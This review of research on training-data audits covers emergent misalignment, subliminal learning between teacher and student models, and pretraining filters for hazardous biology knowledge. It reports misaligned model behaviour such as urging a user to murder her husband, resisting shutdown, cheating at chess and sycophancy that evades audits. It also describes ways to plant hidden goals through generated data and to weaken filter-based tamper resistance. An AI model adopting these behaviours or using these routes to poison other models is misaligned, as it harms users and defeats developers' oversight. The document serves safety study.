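This is a good account of emergent misalignment from harmful data. It explains why bad medical advice works as well as insecure code, and why the code is harmless when the request is educational. Auditors can also apply it by asking whether each answer would hurt someone who relied on it. The account covers the obsolete bird names too, if someone considers them together and asks when people wrote this way. In both cases, though, the auditor has abandoned premise 2, because the data and the behavior share an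 attitude or a period instead of a subject. An ordinary embedding search or topic filter would not make that comparison.

In other cases, the training data and the behavior have no such shared meaning. A numbered list of healthy snacks is not malicious, yet training on lists like it made Llama-2 far more willing to help with harmful requests. Adding current bird names to the training data brought out a 19th-century outlook that the names themselves do not express. Li and colleagues also describe emergent misalignment from training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes may have something in common with contempt for humanity, but such a connection is much easier to think of after seeing the result, and an auditor has to choose what to search for beforehand.

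Ye and colleagues tested whether people can recognize the connection in advance. They collected thousands of data sets that change a model's behavior outside their own subject, then asked machine learning researchers to read some of them and choose which of eight behaviors each would cause, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. One data set consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

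Many of the data sets caused several of the eight behaviors, so a random choice would have been right half of the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time, and a frontier language model 86%. Much of the model's advantage came from how often it chose resistance to shutdown, which two thirds of the data sets caused. When only the behavior that each data set was meant to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

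Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so people would probably do better on ordinary data. But the model's score shows that the texts contain clues to their effects, and that experts who read them for a few minutes miss most of them. Broader meaning can therefore help an auditor who has a capable model to read the data. It helps less with the number sequences that can pass a trait from one model to another, because they contain no words to interpret.

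## Traits carried by data with no related meaning

Those number sequences come from experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through generated data that show no sign of the trait. The experiments deliberately remove any similarity in meaning between the data and the behavior. If the second model still acquires the trait, that contradicts premise 2, which assumes that the data behind a behavior share its subject.

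### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had this "teacher" continue short lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer containing anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction.

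Two groups of student models trained on lists of numbers from teacher models that differed only in their instructions. One teacher was told to favor owls, and the other was given no favorite animal. When asked for their favorite animal, students of the first teacher named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of the second, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This comparison is a rewriting intervention of the kind used to define causal influence.

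The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers removed numbers with negative associations from a misaligned teacher's lists. The student still gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as models with emergent misalignment do. One student told a user who was tired of her husband, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used in the title of its article.

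### Which traits get through

A favorite animal is a very simple trait, and a short prompt can produce the same behavior. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones:

| Trait | Training data from the teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 26.6% for a student of the original model |
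| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 23.5% | 0.0% when the name is male |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number sequences | 58.3% | at most 7.3% for students of teachers that were not steered to cheat |

In the letter-counting experiment, both students trained on answers to the same 11,000 prompts, with the same settings and random seed, after a filter had removed anything about counting or spelling. The data differed only in which model wrote the answers, and this changed the student's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points.

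The French and chess results are less relevant to someone who audits text because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers the teacher wrote. The French habit also passed through plain number sequences, but this took 4.5 million of them, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

The student may also learn something cruder than the trait the researchers had in mind. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat 42% and 39% of the time, respectively, compared with 8% for the original model. These students seem to have learned that cats were important, but not whether to like them. The result was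 different for the color crimson. Students named it as a favorite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and only 3% if the teacher hated it.

### The trait is in the data, but reading does not find it

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether a language model could identify a teacher's trait from the numbers the teacher generated. Each teacher loved one of four animals. The language model saw examples of a teacher's data and proposed prompts that might have produced them. After each round, it received feedback on how well its earlier proposals predicted the data. In 20 runs, it never named the animal. One proposal described a strict solver of number puzzles, which is a sensible reading of the data.

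Hu and colleagues did much better with SALVE, a method that uses the model that generated the numbers. SALVE first trains a sequence of vectors, used in place of the system prompt, to make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to put these vectors into words and keeps the wordings that make the data most probable. SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

This is possible because no prompt predicts the data better, on average, than the one that produced them. If $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt and $s$ is any other, the expected loss is

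$$L(s)=L(s^*)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

where $x$ is a request for numbers and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative. In the experiment, the loss was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt, 0.523 with no prompt and 0.437 with the prompts SALVE found.

The numbers therefore contain information about the animal, but only as small shifts in probability that are meaningful relative to one particular model. An embedding model processes the numbers without reference to that model, so there is no reason to expect it to place them near a text about owls.

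### Why imitation moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about imitation, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of it. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's outputs on the inputs used for imitation, and let the Jacobian $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If $\Delta$ is small,

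$$f(\theta_0+\Delta)-f(\theta_0)\approx J\Delta$$

The student learns to imitate by reducing half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At $\theta_0$, the gradient of this loss is about $-J^\top J\Delta$, so one step of size $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\delta\approx\eta\,J^\top J\Delta$$

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with $\Delta$:

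$$\Delta^\top\delta\approx\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves toward the teacher unless $J\Delta=0$, meaning the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs the student imitates. This argument does not depend on what the inputs are about.

A small example is a model with two weights that both start at 0. Its liking for owls is $w_1$, and its output on number prompts is $w_1+w_2$. The teacher's weights move to $(1,0)$, so its number output rises to 1. A student that imitates only this output changes both weights equally and ends at $(0.5,\,0.5)$. It has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls without any training on owls.

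The trait transfers only if the student and teacher share a starting point. A student that starts at $(5,0)$ instead has a number output of 5, which training lowers to 1. This moves the student to $(3,-2)$, and its liking for owls falls from 5 to 3.

Even with a shared start, the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trait transfers. If the teacher had moved to $(1,-3)$, its number output would be $-2$ and the student would end at $(-1,-1)$. The student would have moved toward the teacher overall, as the theorem requires, but it would now dislike owls. A trait will grow or stay the same in the student if the teacher's change was one small gradient step toward that trait.

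The derivation also assumes a single small step of plain gradient descent, while real students take thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined a full training run. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance.

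The transfer came from a small but persistent alignment between the student's gradient for imitating the extra outputs and the gradient for recognizing digits. Their cosine averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of the imitation gradient from each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before.

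In the owl experiment, the teacher has a different prompt but the same weights, so $\Delta$ is zero and the theorem does not directly apply. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's prompt acts much like steering with a single fixed vector. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a set of weights, so the prompt in effect changes the teacher's weights.

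The student learns a vector similar to the teacher's. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly acquired the trait. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the effect. A single vector does not explain every case. On letter counting, the best vector Dubiński and colleagues found scored 48.8%, while their strongest student scored 59.8% and also handled some counts higher than any in the teacher's training.

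### Different models and a few decisive tokens

The theorem suggests that a trait should not pass reliably between models with different starting weights, and most experiments support this. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from the Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for the control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

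*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation (2026)* explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers. The teacher's preference for owls changes the numbers in ways that depend on arbitrary details of its weights, and only a model with nearly the same weights can link the change back to owls. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect.

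*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions in which traits transfer weakly between different base models. It also discusses phantom transfer, a related method in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a judge model removes any answer that hints at the teacher's preference. Traits cross between models this way, but later investigators found that the remaining answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify. Some of the transfer between models may therefore depend on meaning that the filter missed.

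The signal is also concentrated in a small part of the data. Schrodi and colleagues generated data from teacher models with different favorite animals, always taking each model's most likely next token. The resulting data sets differed only at scattered "divergence tokens". When they excluded these tokens from the student's loss, the effect largely disappeared.

Finding divergence tokens requires extra teachers with other preferences, which an auditor is unlikely to have. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether influence estimates could find the responsible data in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* In one Qwen model, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest influence scores, estimated with EK-FAC, produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on all the tokens. The method worked less well for elephants.

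Scores for entire number sequences were less useful than scores for individual tokens, and for Olmo 3 7B they were nearly useless for every animal except the dog. Dilution is probably the cause here too. Influence estimates can thus find some causes that no search by meaning could, but an auditor could not have known in advance which animals and models they would work for.

### Is the effect an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

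In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA of rank $r=8$ trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Most experiments on open-weight models use LoRA because it needs fewer computing resources.

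Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. With a teacher that preferred wolves, the student named a wolf in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behavior.

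The effect also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in testing as in training. The 50.4% comes from a student that had Qwen's default prompt both times. Without a system prompt in testing, the rate was 12.9%. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect.

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased, instead of rising and then falling. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time.

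Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 500,000 different sequences, it transferred the preference strongly, as did every LoRA rank that Feng and colleagues tested. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many trainable weights can memorize a small data set, but that with more examples it becomes simpler to learn what they have in common, which is the teacher's preference. Consistent with this, penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer in high-rank students, although one might expect them to prevent side effects.

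This reply refutes the claim that subliminal learning happens only with LoRA. It also contradicts Blank and colleagues' finding that the effect requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Feng and colleagues produced the effect with plain gradient descent on 100,000 different sequences. But they reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a developer who chose the learning rate for other reasons might see a weaker effect. They also tested every student with the system prompt it had in training, so their results don't address the finding about matching prompts.

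### Who wrote the data

A search by subject can't detect subliminal learning, and neither can a content filter, since the researchers had already applied one. An auditor can still check the data's provenance, meaning which model wrote it and what training or instructions that model had. In the letter-counting experiment, no subject filter could separate the two sets of answers, but a record of what produced each set would have. According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues likewise suggest that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and training data come from.

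The theorem and the experiments both indicate that the source of training data matters most when the model that generated the data and the model trained on it share a base model. This is common because developers often train new versions of a model on the outputs of earlier ones. An outsider could also set it up deliberately. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, described to Live Science how someone could give a public model a hidden malicious goal and use it to generate useful training data. If other people fine-tuned the same public model on that data, their models might acquire the goal.

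Provenance can give a reason for suspicion, but it does not identify the trait. Numbers from a teacher without a preference come from the same base model and are harmless. The auditor therefore also has to test the teacher, and tests can miss a behavior that appears only under some condition, such as a female name in the prompt. If the trait came from a prompt, SALVE may recover it from the data, provided the auditor has the model that generated the data. Hu and colleagues found SALVE less reliable with steered teachers.

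In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained student models on a sycophantic teacher's output probabilities, with words that signal agreement or correction excluded from the loss. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims, and none of four audits detected this. For such cases, Madl recommends that developers control which teachers they use and how students learn from them.

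It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Dubiński and colleagues note that real training sets are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in meaning with the trait, but they did not test how these differences affect transfer. Much of the model-written text on the web has no record of which model wrote it. Even with a record, an auditor needs to know how a developer will train on the data, because the same 25,800 number sequences had almost no effect under full fine-tuning and a very large effect under rank-1 LoRA.

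## Removing hazardous knowledge by topic

A search by subject has a much better chance with hazardous knowledge than with a preference hidden in numbers. Someone who wants a model that cannot help with a biological weapon might argue as follows:

1. The ability depends on particular facts.
2. A model can learn those facts only from texts on the subject.
3. A filter can find nearly all of those texts.
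4. So a model trained on the remaining text will lack the ability.

The auditor's premise is that the training data behind a behavior share its subject. The claim about where the facts come from is the same premise, applied to the case where it is most likely to hold.

The argument is also unusually easy to test. A topic filter works only if the model needs the deleted texts to learn the ability, and researchers can check this by retraining without them instead of estimating it from gradients.

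### Models that never read about the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that someone could misuse. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to biological threats, so scores serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

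The filter started from a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to the test. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the study. The strict version of the filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part with more specialized text.

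In a milder version, a classifier scored the flagged documents from the final part, and the researchers kept those it rated harmless, which were nearly half. Much of what a word list flags is therefore related to the subject but doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that shows the model each answer separately and compares the probabilities it gives them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's hidden states on text about a forbidden subject.

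The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with some repeated text replacing the deleted documents, so a general shortage of data cannot explain the result. The deleted texts were necessary for most of what the harder test measures.

The knowledge also seems to be absent from the filtered models rather than just hidden. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their scores on the hazardous questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject itself, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

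In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with false information, expecting that training on them would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge, but the models' scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the rewritten texts made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. If so, text on a subject can raise a test score without supplying correct facts, and the filter may have lowered scores partly by removing text that provided this familiarity.

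### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each pretraining document for harmfulness, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained without the filter and 25% for guessing. No other test score fell significantly.

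Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the margin above chance shrank from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which leaves two thirds of it. One likely reason so much remained is that they chose a threshold that spared useful abilities, whereas O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err toward deleting too much. The classifier may also have missed relevant documents. And if the questions were as easy to game as WMDP-Bio, some of the remaining margin does not reflect hazardous knowledge.

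To compare classifiers, the researchers had a language model write harmful and harmless documents, then checked how well each classifier told them apart. A large model given written instructions did best, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a smaller, fine-tuned classifier first and tried adding the large model as a second step. Surprisingly, models trained on data filtered in both steps did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

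Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Recognizing a harmful document may also be a different task from recognizing one that teaches a model something harmful. They suggest that future work use influence functions to find the examples that contribute most to the hazardous scores.

### Whether the knowledge stays out

A developer may care less about what a model knows on release than about how easily someone else can teach it what it lacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured does not come from the missing information.

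Their argument uses the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model outputs. Inside a language model, each attention head decides which earlier tokens to use by taking the inner product of a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. Multiplying all the query weights by a number $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by it leaves this product unchanged:

$$(\alpha q)\cdot(k/\alpha)=q\cdot k$$

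But the rescaling does change how far a gradient step moves the model, so it can make the model learn faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues took the released models from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps. The results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Rescaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
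| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | $\alpha=8$ | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | $\alpha=1/24$ | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the original unfiltered one. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model learn about as slowly as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the data. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing.

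On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by 6 points. With only three runs and a standard deviation of 5 points, this gap could be noise. The attack also used plain gradient descent, and the same rescaling could have a different effect with other optimizers. The dispute is about how long the filter's effect lasts, so it does not affect the finding that the filtered models scored at chance before anyone tampered with them.

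*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that suppressed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The resulting model, with a billion weights, needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This suggests that a filtered model still learns much of what makes medicine easy to pick up, presumably from text on other subjects.

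### Pages and fragments

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, but a model can learn something from a page about a different topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which picked up basic French from English pages that occasionally contained a few words of French, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A search for French pages would have missed these pages, and deleting every page with a French phrase would have removed a lot of good English.

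Rathi and Radford tested whether a filter works better if it removes only the relevant tokens. They also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token to judge whether it was medical, since a word like "virus" can also appear in text about computers. In the most effective version, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. For comparison, they trained other models on data from which a second classifier had removed whole documents.

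They expressed the effect as a slowdown in compute, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token filtering and about 30 times with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Measuring prediction loss makes the filter look good, because the filter directly prevents the model from learning to predict medical words. But token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as "a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

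The difference between 7,000 and 30 suggests that models learn a lot of medicine from pages that a document filter leaves in place. Some of the difference could reflect where each classifier drew the line between medical and other text. But when Rathi and Radford varied that threshold in smaller models, token filtering consistently did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. In this experiment, topic was a good guide to which text taught the models medicine, provided that the filter worked on words and phrases.

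Rathi and Radford want to remove the tokens that improve medical ability, but they acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, which is only a proxy. The classifier could miss some influential tokens because they don't look medical. The researchers consider the proxy a good one at scale, and the results support this for medicine.

Labeling errors were a more immediate problem. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. This fits the three-point example, in which one remaining copy out of a thousand was enough to keep most of the prediction. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also describes getting good labels at scale as a critical challenge. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text.

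### Where the loss falls

Even when a filter removes a subject completely, some of the deleted material may have mattered more than the rest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models were trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and learned to fill in hidden amino acids much as a language model predicts words. Proteins have far cleaner labels than text because a public database records which organism each one comes from.

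Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to three billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Viral proteins made up about 435,000 of the 49.5 million training sequences, or 0.9%. Models trained without them were worse at predicting viral proteins and almost as good at predicting others. The effect grew with model size, as it had for medicine.

In the largest model, however, about 77.5% of the loss in prediction quality was in a single family, the retroviruses, which made up less than 3% of the deleted sequences. Retroviruses were overrepresented in the test, making up at least 18% of its sequences, but that explains only part of the concentration. The main reason is probably that the unfiltered model predicted retroviruses much better than any other family, so its predictions for them could worsen more.

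A second test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using 31 laboratory data sets on viral proteins. Deleting all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score, a rank correlation, by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses but less than 0.02 for two other families. The label "viral" applied equally to every family, so it was no guide to which deletions would matter.

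Other results from the same study support filtering by topic, at least for narrower topics. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families and hardly at all on the rest. The models needed data from a family to predict its proteins well, and data from related viruses was not enough.

Training the filtered models on the deleted sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, so those sequences were enough to produce it, given the rest of the corpus. The training cost less than 80 US dollars even in the most expensive case. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars for someone who already had suitable data.

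Getting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP data sets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous text could be even harder to collect. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so collecting them doesn't pose the same obstacle.

### Facts that no document states

A filter can also fail after removing every document on the subject, if the remaining text implies what it removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can piece a fact together from many documents, none of which states it. This is a form of out-of-context generalization, in which a model uses information that its training data imply but the prompt does not supply.

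In their best-known task, each training example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a meaningless name. One example put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. Paris and London are both about 17,000 km from Sydney, so this distance can't tell them apart. But Paris is about 9,340 km from Cape Town and London about 9,670 km, so a second distance helps, and with enough distances only one major city fits.

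The researchers hid five cities this way, with 5,045 examples for each, and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5. They added noise to the distances, and compared each hidden city only with places at least 2,000 km away so that no example revealed its location by naming a close neighbor. Then they asked the models what City 50337 was, without showing them any distances. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighboring countries.

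The models probably inferred the city during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them, it essentially failed to identify the city. So the fine-tuned models were unlikely to be recalling the distances and working out the answer when asked.

Four other tasks tested different kinds of inference:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
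|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but probabilities favored the right bias in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | A rule such as "add 14" | Stated most simple rules, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than the baseline |
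| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability for the right value |

The coin task shows how little a single document may contribute. Some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so one flip is not enough to tell which coin it came from.

However, a filter for the name "City 50337" would have deleted every example in the city task, because they all contained it. The task shows that a model can learn a fact no document states, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a fact from documents about something else. The mixture task comes closer to testing that, because its examples contained no name for the hidden rules, and the models did poorly on it.

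GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tried on both, so the ability may grow as models improve. Treutlein and colleagues still thought it unlikely that models of that time could make such inferences where safety was at stake, since this would require much more complex reasoning. They had also built their data sets for the purpose. A real corpus would scatter the clues among much irrelevant text, but its variety might help.

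In a related result, the newer model GPT-4.1 acquired a 19th-century persona from obsolete bird names, but adopting a persona is different from reconstructing a technical fact. Nobody appears to have shown a model rebuilding hazardous knowledge that a filter had removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently did not rebuild that knowledge, since they scored at chance on the harder test, but they were small and far less capable than current models. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous abilities from the few examples a filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

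### Which knowledge a topic filter can remove

Topic filters work best on knowledge that is specific and rarely implied by anything else. If a fact appears only in texts on one subject, and nothing elsewhere points to it, a model trained without those texts can't learn it. The answers to WMDP-Bio questions seem to be largely of this kind. Knowledge of a virus family's proteins also seems to be, since the models learned little about one family from the others.

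Filtering by topic is a poor way to remove general skills, because text on almost any subject can teach them. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about the removed subject, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract and use it. Anyone who can supply the right documents in the prompt can therefore get around the filter. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

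Fine-tuning the largest filtered protein model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. On a separate set of viral data, it closed 33%. Part of this ability evidently comes from general knowledge of how mutations affect proteins. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both harmless and harmful uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

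Knowledge that many documents imply is difficult to remove for a similar reason. Just as models learned the construction in "a beautiful five days" from a corpus without such phrases, they might learn a technical fact that follows from textbook principles even if no remaining document states it. We don't know how often this happens in large models. Finding out would require training them on a filtered corpus and testing them for facts that the remaining documents only imply.

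Behavior that requires no special facts seems even harder to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering appears to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets broad domains of knowledge than narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

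Some researchers have suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not to precise facts found in only a small part of the corpus. They have not tested this distinction directly. If they are right, examples of a harmful behavior can help a model learn to avoid it, and removing them by topic can make the behavior more common.

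## Tracing where a persona came from

A sentence in the training data can state a fact but can't state a persona. So when a model takes on a malicious character, people tend to suspect text with malicious characters, such as crime novels or films in which a computer turns on its crew. This is premise 2 of the auditor's inference again. In 2026, several teams investigated such suspicions, some by searching for text that resembled the persona and others by changing the training and measuring what happened.

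### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues had found internal features that make a model misaligned when strengthened, and they also asked what kind of text these features come from. The models have the features before any fine-tuning on harmful data, so the researchers looked to pretraining for their source. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, they substituted one million web pages from an open corpus, divided equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity over all the page's tokens.

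Many of the top pages were about villains, manipulation and domination. They included fan pages about fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse, and vigilante stories that presented harm as self-defense. Other features responded to tone rather than subject. For some of these, the top pages shared little except irony or mockery, and no topic made up more than a tenth of them. Adult advertising strongly activated some features because of its urgent calls to action.

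This ranking is still based on resemblance, even though it uses the model's own features. Someone who learned to recognize sarcasm from an older brother will also recognize it in newspaper columns, but even the most sarcastic columns may have taught them nothing about it. Similarly, a feature that detects villains will be most active on text about villains, regardless of which text the model learned it from.

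Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on well-matched pages, selecting 1,000 for each of three features. For each page, one language model wrote a user request that the page could serve as a reply to, and another cleaned up the page while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced almost no emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that harmful advice had caused in the same models. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.58%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's replies were incoherent. Randomly chosen pages gave similar results.

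The researchers then had a language model write a new question and answer for each page, using the page only as inspiration. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, 10.42% of Gemma 3's replies were misaligned, and fewer than 10% were incoherent. With synthetic pairs inspired by random pages, 3.96% of replies were misaligned. The content of the matched pages therefore contributed to the misalignment, but only after a language model had turned it into an assistant's answers. Even then, the effect was much smaller than that of harmful advice, which had made at least a quarter of the same model's replies misaligned.

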